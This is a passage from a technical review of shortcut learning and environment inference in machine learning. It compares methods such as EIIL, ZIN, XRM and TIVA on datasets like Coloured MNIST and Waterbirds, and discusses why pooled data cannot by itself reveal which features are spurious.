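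Training the reference model for two epochs instead of one reversed which shortcut EIIL reduced. After one epoch, an ERM network's predictions matched the background on 82.6% of balanced validation images and the object on 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. This explains why the first partition mainly exposed the background, but not why the second mainly exposed the object. GroupDRO shows a similar trade-off between shortcuts even when it has perfect labels for one of them, so errors in the inferred groups are not the only cause.

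Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the trade-off with a simple linear model. Each feature adds to or subtracts from the log-odds of the correct label, and removing a shortcut also removes the help it gave where it was right. In the worked example, for images whose shape agrees with the label, the totals are:

| Other features | All features used | Colour removed | Colour and patch removed |
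|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree with the label | 4.68 | 2.48 | 1.10 |
| Only colour disagrees | 0.29 | 2.48 | 1.10 |
| Only the patch disagrees | 1.91 | −0.29 | 1.10 |
| Both disagree | −2.48 | −0.29 | 1.10 |

A positive total means a correct prediction. Removing colour improves the worst total but turns the third row from correct to wrong. Alavi proves that in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers the accuracy of the worst group but can lower the accuracy of other groups. Measuring only worst-group accuracy can therefore miss these losses.

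Deep networks behaved similarly when Alavi removed shortcuts by editing the images. In a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark, randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and randomising both shortcuts raised it to 98.2%.

Alavi also ran EIIL on UrbanCars with a reference model trained for one epoch, but without using group labels to choose the final model. Worst-group accuracy was 25.1%, against 20.0% for ERM. Accuracy dropped by 7.2 points when the background did not match (8.3 for ERM) and by 10.1 points when the object did not match (the same as ERM). EIIL did not produce the earlier trade-off, but it did little to reduce either shortcut. The two experiments differ in several ways, so the choice of final model may be only part of the reason their results differ.

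### Repeating the search

One way to find another spurious feature is to retrain on the first partition, use the new model as the reference and search again. This works in the example with the 80% patch. The retrained model relies on the patch, so it misclassifies the images whose patch disagrees with the label, and the second partition reveals the patch as spurious.

But colour agrees with the label 90% of the time on both sides of that second partition, so a model trained on that partition alone would rely on colour again. The final model has to be invariant across both partitions, which means combining them into four environments of 7,200, 1,800, 800 and 200 images. The smallest environment shrinks quickly with each further shortcut. In UrbanCars, only 20 of the 8,000 training images (0.25%) have both a background and an object that do not match the car.

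The second search can also single out the invariant feature. In Chen and colleagues' dataset with the 70% patch, an ideal model that ignores colour follows shape, so it misclassifies the images whose shape disagrees with the label. The next partition would then expose shape instead of the patch, as in the experiment with few flipped labels. The search gives no warning of this, because it returns a partition for any model that makes mistakes.

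Deciding when to stop is a problem for related methods too. Bonsai, the algorithm in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022), discovers a varied set of features over repeated rounds, but the user fixes the number of rounds in advance. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) argues that Bonsai may miss useful features or discard important ones because it cannot evaluate intermediate results. The 2023 paper proposes a method that looks for new features in each round while explicitly retaining the old ones.

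Alavi's procedure, PEEL (propose, edit, evaluate, learn), has a clearer stopping rule because it tests specific edits, such as replacing the background. It measures how much each edit changes the model's log-odds, retrains on images with the influential edits, and stops when no remaining edit has more effect than irrelevant ones such as flipping the image. Counting changed predictions instead can end the search too soon. On images with eight redundant shortcuts, the log-odds rule found all eight, but counting changed predictions found none in three of five runs, because when one shortcut was edited, the other seven usually kept the prediction the same.

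PEEL reached 94.1% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars with exact edits of the background and object. A variant that derives its hypotheses from the model's mistakes identified both shortcuts, but reached only 72.0% when an image generator made the edits. The mistakes came from validation images in which neither shortcut is correlated with the class. These images included far more exceptions to the shortcuts than held-out data distributed like the training set would.

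Other recent work suggests looking for more than one group at a time. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures how easily a network learns a feature, and reports that this measure missed the slower of two shortcuts in Waterbirds. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) divides images into many groups and ranks them by estimated risk. Across five datasets and three independently trained models, the riskiest 20% of images consistently had higher error rates. The ranking of individual images varied between models, so the groups are a better guide to where to look than single images.

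If a dataset records many attributes, one can test them directly as candidate shortcuts. *Causally Motivated Multi-Shortcut Identification and Removal* (Zheng and Makar, 2022) uses these attributes to identify a sufficient set of shortcuts before training a robust model. The method can handle many attributes, but some of them must correspond to the shortcuts.

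## Why the data alone cannot say which feature is spurious

The worst-case search treats colour and shape the same. Splitting Coloured MNIST by colour agreement gives a colour classifier a group sufficiency gap of 1 and a shape classifier a gap of 0, and splitting by shape agreement swaps the two. A large gap on a worst-case partition therefore shows which feature the reference model uses, but not whether that feature is spurious. A better search would not help, because two datasets with opposite spurious features can look identical when the environments are unknown.

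### Two processes, one dataset

*ZIN* demonstrates this with the two-bit version of Coloured MNIST. With both training environments pooled, there are four types of image:

| Shape | Colour | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with label | Agrees with label | 63.75% |
| Agrees | Disagrees | 11.25% |
| Disagrees | Agrees | 21.25% |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | 3.75% |

In Coloured MNIST, the digit comes first, the label follows from its shape, and the colour follows from the label. But a process in the opposite direction produces the same shares. Suppose the colour comes first and the label matches it 85% of the time. The digit's shape then depends on the label, and how often it matches varies between environments. The paper calls this dataset MCOLOR:

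| Agreement with the label | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST: shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Coloured MNIST: colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| MCOLOR: shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| MCOLOR: colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Shape and colour are independent given the label in every environment, and one of them agrees with the label at a constant rate. The pooled share of images where both agree with the label is therefore 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 in both datasets, and the other three shares are also the same in both.

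The environment labels distinguish the two datasets by showing which rate changes between environments. Without those labels, a method receives the same input in both cases and must return the same result. That result greatly affects accuracy on test data where the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. On such data, a shape classifier is 75% accurate on Coloured MNIST and 10% accurate on MCOLOR, while a colour classifier is 10% accurate on Coloured MNIST and 85% accurate on MCOLOR. Collecting more images from the same mixture would not help, because the two distributions are identical.

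The paper's Theorem 1 generalises the example. Take any distribution of inputs and labels pooled from several environments, with invariant features X_v and spurious features X_s that are related to the label. Another process then produces the same distribution but has different invariant features. The proof constructs this process directly. It draws X_s first, then the label from its distribution given X_s, and finally X_v from its distribution given both:

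$$P(x_s)\,P(y\mid x_s)\,P(x_v\mid y,x_s)=P(x_v,x_s,y)$$

The product is the original distribution, but X_s now causes the label and X_v is an effect of it. Since the paper defines invariant features as the direct causes of the label, the two have exchanged roles. (If there are several invariant features, the proof turns only one of them into an effect.)

The alternative process can be implausible. We know that a green pasture does not turn an animal into a cow, but a table of images and labels does not contain that knowledge.

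### Tests with the roles reversed

The experiments in *ZIN* compare several methods on both datasets, using test sets where the spurious feature is wrong 90% of the time:

| Method | Uses environment labels | Coloured MNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
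| ERM on the invariant feature alone | – | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL's training accuracy on MCOLOR was 74.0%, almost the same as a shape classifier's, so it discarded colour on both datasets. This was a serious mistake on MCOLOR, because the ordinary model was already close to the best possible. Only invariant risk minimisation, which was given the true environments, did well on both.

Pezeshki and colleagues ran a similar test of XRM on four versions of Coloured MNIST. They varied which feature was invariant and which predicted the label better in the pooled data:

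| Invariant feature and its accuracy | Spurious feature and its pooled accuracy | ERM, test | XRM with GroupDRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, 75% | Colour, 85% | 37% | 71% |
| Shape, 85% | Colour, 75% | 67% | 82% |
| Colour, 75% | Shape, 85% | 75% | 40% |
| Colour, 85% | Shape, 75% | 85% | 57% |

XRM helped when the invariant feature was shape, which is harder to learn, and hurt when it was colour. This pattern held regardless of which feature was more accurate. Pezeshki and colleagues accept the impossibility result and point out that nobody could tell from the pooled data whether to use ERM or XRM.

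The exact figures warrant some caution. The two versions in the middle rows have the same pooled distribution, so ordinary training should produce the same kind of model for both. But if the test sets are as described, a classifier that uses shape and colour and scores 67% on one could score at most about 45% on the other, and the reported score is 75%. The runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how the final models were chosen.

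### The assumptions that make environment inference work

Environment inference often works because its users make an assumption about shortcuts, whether or not they state it. Most methods assume that the shortcut is easier to learn than the invariant feature, or at least that the reference model relies mainly on it. Heterogeneous risk minimisation instead assumes that the shortcut's relation to the label varies more between clusters than the invariant feature's does. The results on Waterbirds and CelebA suggest that such assumptions are reasonable for many image datasets. Users still have to state them, because a method returns the same kind of partition even when they are false.

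Several papers from 2026 examine when networks learn shortcuts first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies a linear model with two inputs, a core feature of strength β_c and a spurious feature of strength β_s that agrees with the label with probability α. The condition for the shortcut to dominate is

$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$$

Starting from zero weights, the first step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input's average product with the label (coded as −1 or 1), which is β_c for the core feature and β_s(2α − 1) for the spurious one. To get the larger weight after this step, the spurious feature has to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature with 95% agreement, but five times as strong with 60% agreement.

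The amount of data matters too. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a complex rule is preferred only if it shortens the description of the labels by more than its own extra length. This is more likely when there are more labels to describe. The paper therefore predicts that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows, and its experiments on a partly synthetic benchmark followed this pattern. A reference model trained on a very large dataset may therefore no longer rely on a shortcut that training on a smaller dataset would have exposed.

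The choice of optimiser can also change the order in which a model learns features. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimiser, on MNIST digits with a spurious pixel. Gradient descent concentrates on the dominant feature, while Muon learns both at about the same time. Gradient descent relied less on the pixel when it was faint and the digit dominated, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright. For environment inference, a reference model should rely as much as possible on one feature, so Muon would probably be less suitable for training it when the pixel is bright.

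### Letting side information define the environments

Instead of assuming that shortcuts are easier to learn, one can bring in information from outside the images and labels. Many datasets record when and where someone collected each example, or other metadata. The method in *ZIN*, also called ZIN, allows only this side information, Z, to determine the environments. A function ρ takes the side information and returns the probabilities that the example belongs to each of K environments. The method then solves

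$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\ R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi)-R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi)\Big]$$

Here Φ is the representation, ω is a classifier shared by all environments, and ω_k is a separate classifier for environment k. R is the average loss, and the losses with a subscript weight each example by its probability of being in that environment. If a separate classifier has a lower loss than the shared one, the representation predicts the label differently in that environment, and the bracket is positive. Training chooses ρ to produce environments that maximize this penalty, and Φ to keep it small.

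Two conditions decide whether this works. Let H(Y | X) be the lowest expected cross-entropy loss that any predictor can reach from X. The invariance preserving condition is that no partition based on the side information improves prediction from the invariant features:

$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)\quad\text{for every }\rho$$

The non-invariance distinguishing condition is that for every spurious feature, some partition does improve prediction from it, by at least a fixed amount C > 0:

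$$H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C\quad\text{for some }\rho$$

The supplied environments of Coloured MNIST meet both conditions, but only narrowly. With natural logarithms, the lowest loss from shape alone is 0.562, whether or not the environment is known. The lowest loss from colour alone falls from 0.423 to 0.413 when the environment is known. A model that uses both features has a loss of 0.354 and a penalty of 0.0085. Shape alone therefore gives a lower objective value only if λ is greater than about 24, because (0.562 − 0.354)/0.0085 ≈ 24.

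*ZIN* proves that with a suitable λ, the objective selects exactly the invariant features if both conditions and a few further assumptions hold. One of these assumptions is that every feature carries some information about the label that the others lack. Both conditions are also necessary. If the invariance preserving condition fails, the objective can penalise and drop a good feature. If the distinguishing condition fails, it keeps a spurious feature, because the feature lowers the loss and adds no penalty. The proofs cover selecting features from a list and, with squared error, linear mixtures of features, but not deep networks in general.

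### Why free assignment breaks the guarantee

EIIL gives every example its own environment probability, which amounts to using the example's index as side information. The index identifies the example and therefore its label, so one possible partition is the split by label. Under that partition, the environment determines the label, so H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) is 0 and the invariance preserving condition fails unless the invariant features already predict the label perfectly.

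The effect on ZIN's objective is easy to calculate. With the split by label, the separate classifiers have zero loss, so the penalty is the shared classifier's entire loss. This is the largest value it can have, and the objective becomes

$$R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda R(\omega,\Phi)=(1+\lambda)\,R(\omega,\Phi)$$

This is ordinary training multiplied by a constant. Giving the search complete freedom therefore removes all of the objective's preference for invariance.

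EIIL's search splits the data by the reference model's mistakes instead of by label. This is why EIIL can succeed on Coloured MNIST despite violating the condition, and why it fails on MCOLOR.

### Choosing the side information

The side information must affect the label only through the invariant features, or be unrelated to the label. It must also be related to whatever makes the spurious features unstable. *ZIN* gives the example of a photograph's time, location and temperature. A direct cause or effect of the label is unsuitable, because it carries information about the label that the invariant features do not. Within these limits, *ZIN* recommends using as much side information as possible.

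Choosing the side information requires causal knowledge, so this advice does not get around the impossibility theorem. But people who know how a dataset came about can often judge more reliably whether a photograph's date affects its label than whether a network will learn the background before the bird.

An experiment with artificial data shows what happens when the choice is wrong. Each example has a location with two coordinates, and the shortcut's reliability changes only along the north–south coordinate (the name is only for illustration). The table shows accuracy on the worst of four test environments:

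| Information that determines the environments | Condition it violates | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | None | 77.3% |
| North–south coordinate | None | 77.2% |
| East–west coordinate | Non-invariance distinguishing | 16.8% |
| Input features | Invariance preserving | 26.0% |
| Input features and label | Invariance preserving | 58.9% |

The east–west coordinate gave about the same result as ERM (16.6%), since it contains no information about the shortcut. Using the input features and label gave about the same result as EIIL (58.7%). This similarity comes from the program, which replaces the penalty with squared gradients, finds a partition while training an ordinary model, and then keeps the partition fixed for the invariant training. In practice ZIN therefore also works in two stages, although the paper criticises EIIL for doing so. It differs from EIIL mainly in restricting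 the partition.

### Results with time, place and metadata

Another experiment used time as side information. The shortcut almost always agreed with the label in the first half of the period and agreed less often in the second half. The last four columns show accuracy on the worst test environment, where the shortcut was usually wrong:

| Reliability of invariant feature | Average reliability of shortcut | ERM | EIIL | ZIN | True environments |
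|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| 90% | 95% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| 80% | 85% | 25.8% | 49.2% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| 80% | 90% | 15.1% | 56.4% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| 80% | 95% | 7.6% | 59.4% | 64.7% | 65.3% |

EIIL did far worse than ERM in the top row. The invariant feature is more reliable than the shortcut there, so the reference model relies on it and the search identifies it as spurious, as in the label-noise experiment. EIIL improved as the shortcut became stronger relative to the invariant feature. ZIN stayed within one percentage point of invariant risk minimisation with the true environments throughout. Both of these methods did worse as the shortcut's reliability became more similar in the two halves of the period.

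On CelebA, the task was to recognise smiling, with gender as the shortcut. ZIN used up to seven recorded attributes, such as age and glasses, as side information, but not gender. Its accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% with one attribute, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. ERM reached 47.6%, EIIL 50.5%, and invariant risk minimisation with gender labels 75.0%. One of the seven attributes was high cheekbones. Smiling raises the cheeks, so this attribute may be an effect of the label, and the paper's rule excludes such attributes.

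The violation is clearer in the land cover experiment, which trains on satellite data from outside Africa and tests on data from Africa. ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy when location determined the environments and 62.5% when climate did. According to the paper, this is because climate is directly informative about vegetation type. EIIL, which uses no side information, reached 64.8%, so unsuitable side information can be worse than none.

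The quality of the side information also matters. In a house-price experiment in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (2026), shuffling this information raised the mean squared error from 0.41 to 0.51 for the paper's method and from 0.48 to 0.70 for a competing one.

Using time also requires choosing how finely to divide it. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous Invariance Learning*, split the 50,000 images of Coloured MNIST into more and more environments. With 1,024 environments of about 49 images each, IRMv1's test accuracy fell to 50.4%, no better than guessing. REx, a related method that penalises differences in loss between environments, fell to 51.7%. Their analysis of REx shows that, for a fixed amount of data, the part of the penalty due to real instability grows in proportion to the number of environments, while the part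 due to sampling noise grows with the square of that number. They suggest predicting the time from the model's features, with and without the label. If the label does not improve the prediction, the features are invariant over time. This method reached 67.2% with the same 1,024 environments. ZIN avoids most of the problem by grouping all the times into a few environments, two by default.

### Looking for side information inside the input

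*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduces TIVA, a method meant to work without anyone choosing the side information. TIVA looks for parts of the input that are statistically independent of the label and uses them to define the environments. For example, it could use a camera setting that affects an image's colours but is unrelated to the object.

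The argument depends on two assumptions about the causal graph, the diagram of which variables influence which. The Markov assumption is that a variable is independent of everything it does not influence, once its direct causes are known. The faithfulness assumption is that variables are independent only when the graph implies it, not because influences happen to cancel. If part of the input is independent of the label, faithfulness implies that this part is not an effect of the label. The Markov assumption then implies that this part adds nothing to the prediction once the invariant features are known, which is the invariance preserving condition. The label-independent part must also reveal the instability of every spurious feature.

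Tan and colleagues do not contradict the impossibility theorem, because they assume faithfulness, which excludes some of the alternative processes. But this assumption can fail, as it does in Coloured MNIST, an example that is not in their paper. Colour and shape indicate the same label in 67.5% of images with label 1 and in 67.5% of images with label 0, so whether they agree is independent of the label. Yet among images of the digits 5 to 9, the share with label 1 is 94% when colour and shape agree and 35% when they conflict. Splitting the data into environments by whether they agree would therefore make shape look highly unstable. Faithfulness fails here because the symmetry between the two labels produces an exact cancellation.

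The guarantee can hold only if the predictor has no access to the features that define the environments. The theorem assumes that adding a feature to a predictor cannot remove the penalty for a spurious one, but adding the features that define the environments does remove it. The predictor's inputs then determine each example's environment, so separate classifiers for each environment cannot improve on the predictor, and the penalty is zero however much it relies on the spurious feature.

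TIVA's results are mixed. Tan and colleagues tested one version that selects existing features and one that learns new ones with a network:

| Test | ERM | EIIL | ZIN | TIVA, selected features | TIVA, learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, worst accuracy | 47.6% | 50.5% | 67.3% | 45.7% | 60.3% |
| Land cover in Africa, accuracy | 58.3% | 64.8% | 66.1% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| House prices, worst squared error | 0.670 | 1.391 | 0.482 | 0.429 | 0.427 |
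| Artificial data, bottom row of the earlier table | 7.6% | 59.4% | 64.7% | 34.8% | 34.3% |

It did better than ZIN on land cover and house prices without anyone choosing the side information, but much worse than both ZIN and EIIL on the artificial data with the strongest shortcut.

### When known environments are still not enough

Even with correct environment labels, finding the invariant features can take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues prove this in their 2026 paper, assuming that it is hard to find the one hidden combination of a few inputs, among many, on which a label depends. They add a single spurious input to such data and vary its relation to the label between environments. Comparing the environments reveals that the added input is unstable, but the hidden combination remains as hard to find as before. Trying every combination works with a moderate number of examples,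 though any fast algorithm that worked would also solve the original search problem. The construction needs only two environments.

This is a worst-case result, and Zhou and colleagues list kinds of data for which fast methods work, such as data whose spurious features have visibly different correlations with the label in different environments. In their simulations, which usually had 4 invariant features among 20, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. There are only 4,845 ways to choose 4 features from 20, but with thousands of features there are far too many combinations to search.

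Their other main result is for a model in which the spurious features depend on the label. If these spurious features behave the same way in every environment, the invariant features are impossible to identify, even with unlimited data. They measure the diversity of the environments with the separation parameter γ. In simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly selected features from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, using ten times as many examples increased it from 70% to 100%. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) similarly reports that adding an environment with all the spurious relations reversed helped recover the true predictors more than adding a copy of an existing environment.

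The evidence from images is harder to interpret. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of invariant risk minimisation rose from 74% in the low-diversity setting to 86% in the high-diversity setting. But the accuracy of ERM, which ignores environments, also rose, from 68% to 84%. Zhou and colleagues created the high-diversity setting by weakening the shortcut overall, so much of the improvement probably came from easier data.

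One suggested practical check is to measure how much each feature's correlation with the label varies across environments. In the supplied environments of Coloured MNIST, colour's correlation ranges from 0.6 to 0.8, while shape's stays at 0.5. The check is informative only if the environments come from outside the model. If they are instead built from the reference model's mistakes, the correlation varies most for whichever feature that model happens to use.

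### When a spurious feature is worth keeping

Identifying a spurious feature does not settle whether to remove it. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, show that it can improve predictions in new environments when nobody has measured some of the label's causes. In their example, an outcome Y depends on an unobserved cause C₁ and an observed cause C₂. A third variable X does not affect Y but carries information about C₁:

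$$Y=C_1+C_2+\varepsilon_Y,\qquad X=C_1-C_2+\varepsilon_X$$

All the causes and noise terms have variance 1. Predicting Y from C₂ alone gives a mean squared error of 2, and adding X lowers it to 1.5. If a new environment adds noise of variance δ² to X, the error of the predictor that uses both becomes 1.5 + δ²/4. X is therefore useful until δ² reaches 2, and harmful beyond that.

Zuo and Wang's method fits one predictor for each set of variables and learns from several environments which set to use. In a new environment, it chooses a set using only the distribution of the inputs. In this example, a large increase in the variance of X suggests that X has become unreliable. On records of bicycle rentals in Washington, with each day as an environment, the method had an error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression. Invariant causal prediction found no invariant set of weather variables,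 so it predicted a constant and had an error of 47.4. A more flexible method that adjusted every coefficient to the day had the lowest error, 30.4. On census data about income, the adaptive methods improved on ordinary regression by less than 1%.

No rule based on unlabelled inputs can always choose correctly between keeping and dropping X. Suppose the extra noise affects the unobserved cause C₁ instead of X. The variance of X increases by the same amount, and the distribution of the observed inputs is identical in the two cases. But X is now more informative about Y and should be kept, whereas with enough noise in X itself it should be dropped. Zuo and Wang conclude that the choice requires knowledge of which changes are likely.
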